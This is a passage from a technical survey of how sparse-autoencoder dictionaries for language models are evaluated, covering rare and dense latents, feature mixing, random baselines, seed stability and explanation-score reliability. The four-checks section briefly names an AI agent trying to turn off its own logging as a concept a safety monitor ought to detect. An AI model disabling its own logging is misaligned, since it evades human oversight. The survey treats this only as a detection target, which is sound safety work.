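Computing the cosine similarity between the encoder vectors of every pair of latents can find a cluster like this. For random directions in 2,048 dimensions, these similarities vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so thousands of values above 0.95 are unmistakable. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, which a computer can handle easily. Comparing each latent with the group's average, as Nanda did, takes less computation but can miss a problem if the group contains several clusters. Checking the decoder vectors instead would have missed the cluster, because they pointed in many different directions.

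The second check is whether latents fire together more often than chance would predict:

$$\text{lift}_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{r_i\,r_j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire. Independent latents have a lift of 1. If two latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they would fire together about once in 100 million tokens if they were independent. If they always fire together, their lift is 10,000. This check is useful even when the encoder vectors match, because two latents with the same direction but different biases can fire at different rates.

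Nanda could not work out what the shared direction meant. The texts that activated it most had little in common, and small edits unrelated to their meaning weakened the activation. A second SAE with a different seed found almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.96, so he suspected it was a real property of the model. He also trained an SAE whose weights could not use that direction, but its rare latents clustered around a new one.

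Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, offers a less interesting explanation. The rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active on any text. The SAE subtracts a constant from its input, so the encoder receives a nearly constant value from these neurons, and weights on them act as an extra negative bias. Latents that never learn a useful direction all end up with these weights because the weights suppress firing. On this account, the cluster consists of latents that the sparsity penalty disabled early in training.

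This would explain why the direction recurs across seeds without representing a concept, so agreement between seeds is not enough to show that a latent matches a feature. The rare latents began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion tokens, which doesn't quite fit this explanation because dying latents should have become rarer. Nanda's code also did not keep the decoder vectors at length 1, which may have affected the results. When he used the same settings on a two-layer model, he got dead latents but few very rare ones, so the cluster does not appear in every SAE.

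### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Dense latents, which fire on more than about 10% of tokens, are at the other end of the histogram. Researchers have often treated them as defects. In the same 2024 notes, Anthropic describes a new sparsity penalty that improved both mean L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But its latents were much harder to interpret, which the researchers traced to a larger number of dense latents. They could not fix the problem and set the method aside.

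Standard training does little to discourage dense latents, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in 2025. A penalty on L0 depends only on the sum of the firing rates. A hundred latents that fire on half of all tokens cost the same as 10,000 latents that fire on 0.5%, because mean L0 is 50 in both cases. Smith and colleagues added a term for the squared rates, which gives a penalty of the form

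$$\lambda \sum_i r_i\left(1 + \frac{r_i}{c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the firing rate at which the second term matches the first. With $c$ at 10%, the hundred dense latents cost $300\lambda$ and the 10,000 sparse ones cost $52.5\lambda$. This removed most dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse at the same L0. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used an aggressive version of this approach and eliminated every latent with a firing rate above 10%.

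To judge whether the change helped, Smith and colleagues weighted each latent's explanation score by its firing rate. The usual average gives every latent the same weight, however often a user will encounter it. Suppose 50 of 100,000 latents fire on 40% of tokens and have explanations that score 0.5, while the others score 0.9 and add 30 to mean L0. The usual average is 0.90. The weighted average is

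$$\frac{20 \times 0.5 + 30 \times 0.9}{50} = 0.74$$

In the experiments, the usual average showed no clear pattern, while the average weighted by firing rate tended to favor the new penalty over the standard JumpReLU penalty. But under this weighting, a latent that fires once in a million tokens counts 1/400,000 as much as one that fires on 40% of them. An evaluator who cares about rare behaviors therefore needs separate scores for rare latents.

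A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that describes the penalty, objected that dense latents might represent something the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could improve explanation scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model. The researchers agreed that this was plausible.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training. They removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense latents from Gemma-2-2B's layer 25 activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. When they removed the directions of an equal number of other latents instead, dense latents still formed. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

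They also found that most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line. To measure this, they gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

which is close to 1 if some other latent has both an opposite encoder vector and an opposite decoder vector. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

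Some dense latents have identifiable roles. Several track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which could be useful to the model on every token. At layer 25, a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token.

Another group of latents seems to represent whatever topic the current text is about. Sun and colleagues steered the model with pairs of these latents and asked a judge model which latent's examples each output resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge could not tell in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. An explanation score based on passages from many texts would probably make these latents look meaningless.

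The removal experiment is good evidence that something in the model's activations produces dense latents, but weaker evidence that each latent matches a feature. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that the space spanned by the dense latents was stable across seeds but the individual latents were not. Because dense latents fire together so often, many different sets of directions can reconstruct that space equally well. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

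Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a similar split. Its researchers examined the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and found plausible meanings for six, including ones for commas and line breaks. They found no opposite pairs but had no strong reason to expect any, because a transcoder's latents describe changes a layer makes rather than the contents of one activation.

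A high firing rate is therefore a reason to examine a latent rather than delete it. Dense latents are usually few enough to check individually. The first things to check are whether each one has an opposite partner and how removing it changes the model's output. When comparing seeds, the evaluator should look at the space that the dense latents span, since a latent with no match in another run may still describe part of the same space.

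## Testing whether a well-scoring dictionary found the right features

An SAE can have no dead latents and an ordinary spread of firing rates and still have the wrong dictionary. Each latent may mix several features, or the rarer features may have no latent. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so researchers have studied the problem on artificial activations built from features they chose. In one test, a trained SAE with the wrong directions had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with exactly the right directions.

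### How a low L0 favors the wrong dictionary

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on activations built from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 present in each input. They let the SAEs use only 5 latents per input. A correct dictionary therefore has to leave out more than half of the features in an average input, so latents that each mix parts of several features can reconstruct more of the activation.

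An example with two features shows why. Suppose 40% of inputs contain only feature $f_1$, 40% contain both $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the remaining 20% contain neither. The features have length 1 and are at right angles. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input, at whatever strength fits that input best.

With the correct dictionary, the latents' directions are $f_1$ and $f_2$. The SAE reconstructs $f_1$ with no error when it occurs alone. When both features are present, the SAE has to omit one, which gives a squared error of 1. The expected error is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$.

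Now turn the first latent partway toward $f_2$:

$$d_1 = \frac{0.6\,f_1 + 0.4\,f_2}{\sqrt{0.52}}$$

The error on an input is its squared length minus the square of the latent's strength. On $f_1$ alone, that is $1 - 0.6^2/0.52 = 0.308$, so these inputs get worse. On inputs with both features it is $2 - 1/0.52 = 0.077$, a large improvement. The expected error falls to

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 = 0.154$$

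The correct dictionary explains 67% of the squared norm, and the mixed one explains 87%. If the first latent instead stays at $f_1$ and the second points halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$, the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly, even though it has no latent for $f_2$.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for SAEs without biases. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Turning latent $i$ slightly toward feature $j$ changes the expected error at the rate

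$$-2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i\,m_j]$$

where $P$ is the probability that the SAE uses latent $i$ while feature $j$ is present but left out, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features in those cases. The rate is always negative, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

The experiments used SAEs with biases. When inputs contained an average of two out of five features, an SAE that started from the correct dictionary and could use 1.8 latents per input drifted away from that dictionary. Each latent added a positive component of features that tended to occur with its own feature and a negative component of features that tended not to. Uncorrelated features did not mix, although the proof implies that they should. A plausible reason is that a bias can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, so mixing features helps only when they are correlated.

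Negative mixing could affect a great many latents in a language model, because most concepts rarely occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering the model with that latent would also push it away from Harry Potter, and the latent's description would not explain why.

Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. When L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary scores worse on this plot than one that mixes features. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but in the 50-feature test many latents stayed correct at an L0 of 18, while every latent was affected at an L0 of 5. Errors from a low L0 are also harder to undo. SAEs that began training at an L0 of 20 and were lowered to 11 found the right features, but those that began at 2 and were raised to 11 did not fully recover.

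For real models, where the true L0 is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that needs only the decoder. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions resemble one another and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks peaked near that L0. Most of the public SAEs surveyed have an L0 below 100, so this mixing may be common.

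The check is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best value, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. There may be no single best L0, since at 750 some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. $c_{\text{dec}}$ is also an average over about 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, so a few dozen badly mixed latents would hardly change it.

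### Recovering 3,200 known features

An SAE with the right L0 can still learn the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

In the easier version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it uses a fixed number of latents on every input, which leaves fewer other ways to reconstruct the data.

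In the harder version, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance therefore did not reveal a fivefold difference in how many features the SAEs found.

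An SAE can miss many features and still score well because of how the feature frequencies were drawn. An SAE that found only the most common 43% of features would miss only about 1.4% of all occurrences. The most common 8% account for about 55% of occurrences, and an SAE that finds only those can still reduce the error on the rest by mixing directions.

The features in this test occurred independently, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, the larger artificial benchmark with correlated features. For each true feature, they found the highest cosine similarity with any latent, then averaged these values over the features.

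| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Mean best cosine, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Mean best cosine, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Explained variance did better here than in the first test. At an L0 of 20, it ranked the four designs correctly. But very different dictionaries can get the same score. TopK at 20 and BatchTopK at 100 both explained about 89% of the variance, but their mean best cosines were 0.644 and 0.489.

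TopK's advantage in these tests did not carry over when Korznikov and colleagues moved to real activations, and they regard it as a product of the simplified setup. The tests are therefore not good evidence that TopK finds the right features in language models.

### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

On real activations, nobody can count recovered features, but an evaluator can ask how well an SAE scores when part of it never learns. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such baselines:

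- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions may move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The main comparison uses BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The figures are means over three seeds, except for the explanation scores, which come from one run. The causal editing score comes from RAVEL.

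| SAE | Explained variance | Explanation score | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | not listed | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | above 0.7 for about 30% of latents | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract states that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but each comparison uses the best baseline for that score. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. The frozen decoder gets 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder gets 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing.

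Across three layers in two models, the trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the other 19 probing and editing comparisons. The probing gaps look small partly because guessing scores 0.5. The frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the soft-frozen decoder keeps 72%.

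The editing score has a similar floor. It averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen baseline collapsed, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The trained and random SAEs nearly tie in that model mostly because neither could edit much. The result for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is more informative because the trained SAE scores well above the floor.

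How surprising the results are also depends on what each baseline can still learn. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, so a latent can come to fire on French text even though its decoder direction is random. Probing uses only the latents' activations, which may be why this baseline does so well on it. The frozen encoder's probing score is more worrying, because its latents respond to random directions. But with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit almost any broad concept by chance.

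The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because its directions can still move partway toward a feature. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the latents is below $10^{-315}$, which rules out a close match but not a partial one. They also tried tighter limits on how far the directions can move, which better answers the objection.

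| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with a new direction | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

A dictionary whose directions can barely move during training still gets most of the editing score. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE learned the model's features. The baselines don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

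One objection to testing single latents is that SAEs represent concepts with groups of them. Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and steer latents one at a time. They also repeated the probing test with five latents per concept, and the best baseline came within 3 to 8% of the trained SAE. For BatchTopK at layer 12, accuracy was 0.849 for the trained SAE and 0.797 for the best baseline, or about 15 errors per 100 texts against 20. This advantage is real but modest for an SAE that is supposed to have found the right concepts.

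Randomizing the language model gives a related test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random parameters and found that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models. The later conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". A random model still receives real text, so its activations depend on the words in it. A latent that fires on a particular word can get an accurate description without reflecting anything the model learned.

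### Rare concepts the model knows and the dictionary lacks

The artificial tests suggest that SAEs miss mostly rare features, and there is similar evidence from a production model. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

Because training minimizes an average, it puts little pressure on an SAE to fill such gaps. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens must reduce the error 1,000 times as much per firing as one that fires once in 10,000 to improve the average equally. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries before they had their own latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of around a billion latents.

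The borough test is a good template for other evaluations because it starts from something the language model has demonstrably learned. But a correct answer from the whole model doesn't prove that the concept is present in the layer the SAE was trained on. The model could retrieve some borough names only in a later layer, in which case the SAE's layer would contain nothing about them for the dictionary to capture.

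In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to cover rare concepts without an enormous dictionary. They took an existing SAE with 16,384 latents and continued training it on text from one subject. For physics, they started with a sample of 9,200 tokens, searched a web corpus for similar passages, and trained on the resulting 13.9 million tokens. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on the other format.

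They then ranked the tokens in physics papers by frequency and checked whether each was among the ten tokens that some latent promotes most strongly. The specialized SAE covered many more of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on general text. This is indirect evidence, since a latent can promote a word without detecting the concept behind it.

Muhamed and colleagues also replace the average loss with a tilted loss that gives more weight to the worst cases:

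$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,L_i}\right)$$

$L_i$ is the loss on token $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 0.2 and one has a loss of 5.

| $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight of the bad token in training |
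|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.205 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.314 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.58 | 94% |
| no limit | 5 | 100% |

With the tilted loss, the SAE covered more rare concepts and degraded the model's predictions about as much as without it, but its latents gave less precise control over individual concepts. The tilt is also risky because it gives weight to large losses whatever their cause. Massive activations can have very large squared errors, so an evaluator should check that the tilted loss has not mainly improved reconstruction of the first token of each text.

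The clearest practical gain came from specialized SAEs trained with the ordinary loss. Muhamed and colleagues started with a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses on a sample in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They removed gender-related latents and tested the classifier on a balanced sample. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 12.5% higher with the specialized SAE than with the general one. But the developer has to choose the subject in advance, so a specialized SAE doesn't protect against a rare behavior nobody thought to look for.

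### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE finds features that are really in the model, a second SAE with different random starting weights should find them too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. All the runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in that run.

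On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this mean combines two very different groups. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% were still unstable.

This test distinguishes trained models from random ones, which explanation scores fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but the latents could still get high explanation scores.

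Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did much less harm to explained variance and next-token predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower firing rates. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that unstable latents matter little individually. But both measures are averages over tokens, so neither could show whether a few of these latents matter a lot on rare inputs.

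An unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. As a group, the unstable latents spanned nearly the same space in each run, although their individual directions changed. In a test with artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 known features in a plane. The SAEs found the plane consistently, but the latents for those features reappeared only about 25% of the time. When a latent has no match in the second run, an evaluator should therefore check whether several latents from that run can together reconstruct it, as with dense latents.

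Reproducibility can also conflict with other scores.

| SAE on GPT-2 | Mean L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Choosing among these SAEs by explained variance would select the one with the fewest stable latents. But choosing by stability can also mislead, because the most stable TopK SAE is the one with the lowest L0, and a low L0 causes correlated features to mix. The correlations come from the data and are the same in every run, so the mixing probably recurs too. Two SAEs can then agree closely and both be wrong, as may have happened with the cluster of rare latents in Nanda's replication.

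Reconstruction usually stabilizes long before the latents do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They paired latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a strict match only when both pairings agreed and both similarities exceeded 0.7.

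| BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Both pairings agree | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million tokens | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million tokens | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, and the one trained on 5 million was only slightly worse. The looser measure is misleading at this stage. Both pairings agreed on one pair of latents from a ReLU SAE, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, but the first latent's description was about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code.

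This study varied the amount of data rather than the seed, and the runs may have shared their starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. If they did share starting weights, part of the agreement would come from that, and runs with different seeds might agree less.

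A similarity score also needs to be compared with the score for random directions. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of about 0.08, and this value is higher for smaller models. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML 2026, reports runs with limited compute in which reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when latents fire lagged behind.

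Developers can also train SAEs to agree across seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction and reports much higher similarity between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

### Four checks, in order

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious.

1. **Test the training recipe on known features.** The evaluator should use many more features than dimensions, make some of them correlated, and spread their frequencies over several orders of magnitude. The result should be the share of features recovered in each frequency band. A recipe that misses rare features here will probably miss them in a language model, where the problem is harder. Success is weaker evidence, as TopK's results on real activations show. The evaluator should also repeat the test with L0 set to half the true value, since nobody knows the true value for a real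 model.

2. **Train random baselines.** Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data and with the same settings as the SAE under test, using several seeds where possible, and reading the gap separately for each score. The evaluator should also state what each score would be for an SAE that had learned nothing. If a frozen version does as well as the trained SAE on some score, that score can't support a claim that the SAE found the model's features. Explanation scores need particular care because they can also vary with how the evaluator runs the test.

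3. **Train a second seed.** *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best similarity, the share of latents with a match above 0.7, and the share that meet the stricter rule for both encoder and decoder. An evaluator can compute all three for every latent from a single extra run. One extra run cannot distinguish a latent that reappears half the time from one that almost always does, so any latent that a published claim depends on deserves several more. Results should be broken down by firing rate, because stable common latents could otherwise hide unstable rare ones.

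4. **Check a list of required rare concepts.** The user should write this list before seeing the dictionary. For a monitor, it might include requests for a nerve agent recipe in Korean or an AI agent's attempt to turn off its own logging. For each concept, the evaluator collects positive examples along with negative ones that are similar in topic, picks the best latent on half of them, and tests it on the other half. A classifier trained on the raw activations should take the same test, as should the best latent from a random baseline. If the classifier succeeds and the latent fails, the layer contains the information but no single latent captures it. If both fail, the concept may be absent from that layer, or there may be too few examples to tell. If even the random baseline's latent succeeds, the negative examples are too easy and the evaluator needs harder ones.

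## Checking explanations and circuits case by case

Most users of an SAE read the descriptions of only a few latents, and any of those descriptions can be wrong even if the dictionary as a whole passes every check so far. Similarly, a circuit, the set of components that researchers think carry out a task, may match the full model on most prompts for that task but not all. Researchers usually publish a mean score for both descriptions and circuits, so finding the failures requires testing latents and prompts one at a time.

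### How a description gets its score

Automated explanation scoring uses two language models. The first, the explainer, reads about ten passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes a description of the latent. The second, the scorer, uses that description to answer questions about test passages. SAEBench uses detection, one of several versions of this test.

- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths.
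- **Detection:** the scorer sorts passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't. Guessing scores 0.5.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- **Purity:** the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept. The score is high if the latent fires most strongly on the passages that express it.

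The result depends on how good the description is, but also on the passages, the text collection they come from and the two language models.

### Stable means, unstable latents

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter by scoring the same latents repeatedly and changing one choice at a time. They used about 250 latents from each of two SAEs, one for the small model Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B. They tried four text collections, two explainers, three rewordings of each description, and five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated each latent most strongly. They used the same scorer model throughout.

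They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a latent}}}$$

This measure is 1 if each latent gets the same score every time, and about 0 if repeated scores for one latent vary as much as scores for different latents. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M.

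| Score | Range of means over five draws | ICC, new draw | ICC, new text collection | ICC, reworded description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.124 to 0.522 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Detection | 0.611 to 0.629 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.534 to 0.543 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Purity | 0.302 to 0.623 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Mean detection scores hardly changed between draws of passages, but the scores of individual latents changed substantially. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. With 240 latents, that is an average overlap of 0.4 latents. A researcher who picked the ten best-explained latents to study more closely would therefore get an almost entirely different ten after redrawing the passages.

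van der Ben and colleagues conclude that stable means hide unstable latents. This is true of detection and fuzzing, but the means for simulation and purity also changed a lot between draws. With about 240 latents, independent draws should move the mean simulation score by only about 0.02, and it moved by up to 0.65. Something common to all the latents in a draw must have changed, and the study does not identify it.

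The detection test also used only ten passages that activated the latent and ten that didn't. Even if every latent had an equally good description, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.07 around a mean of 0.62. The actual standard deviation was 0.05 to 0.06, so the test may have been too small to detect any real differences between latents.

Averaging over several draws helps. If one draw has reliability $\rho$, the mean of $m$ draws has reliability

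$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia-160M to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, and about 39 on Apertus-8B, where $\rho$ was only 0.07. For simulation and purity, $\rho$ was about zero, so more draws of the same kind would not help.

Comparing the descriptions from different draws does not reveal how much the scores vary. One latent got five nearly identical descriptions, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Score differences between text collections are harder to interpret, because different scores on code and on Wikipedia may be correct for a latent that represents programming terms. But rankings also differed between the Pile and C4, even though both contain general web text.

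The SAE's design mattered much less than these choices. In seven of the eight combinations of score and model, it accounted for at most 3% of the variance. For the eighth, detection on Apertus-8B, the paper gives 15% in one place and 11% in another. A small difference in mean explanation score between two SAEs from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is easier to interpret.

### Scoring well without the description

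A high, stable score can also come from the way the test was built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents with their descriptions. In passages that activate a latent, the software marks only the tokens where the latent fires fairly strongly. In other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens in the activating passages are active at any strength. The other passages usually have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the activating passages.

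For 500 latents from GPT-2, a rule that only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the fixed number of marks. A version without this information still scored 90.2% on 500 new latents, compared with 84.4% for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on a small sample from Gemma-2-2B.

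Chen found no evidence that the language models were exploiting these marks. When he removed the cue, one model's average score did not change. He does not conclude that published rankings are wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that does not use the description can score higher. Repeating the test with different passages, as van der Ben and colleagues did, would not expose this problem, because the same cue is present every time.

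An evaluator can check for it by giving the scorer another latent's description. In a simulation test on ordinary passages, Chen got a mean correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Doing this for each latent gives every score its own baseline, just as random dictionaries give a baseline for a whole SAE.

### Passages where the latent should fire but doesn't

Suppose a latent fires on half of all harmful requests, and its description is "harmful requests". In a detection test, every activating passage fits the description, and the random passages almost never contain a harmful request. The latent can get a perfect score even though a monitor that relied on it would miss half the harmful requests.

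Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for this directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collect 15 short passages that activate it and have a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They give the language model the passages but no written description, so a bad description cannot lower the score. In early tests, adding descriptions made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

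They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The test used only ten passages per latent, so a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on five or fewer of them about 3% of the time. Chance could therefore explain many of the 82 latents, but not the 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

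The new passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The judges saw 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with a high explanation score. They rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the latent's usual examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latent rather than the quality of the passages. One possible cause is absorption by more specific latents.

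The correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24, so neither measure can replace the other. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, although larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better.

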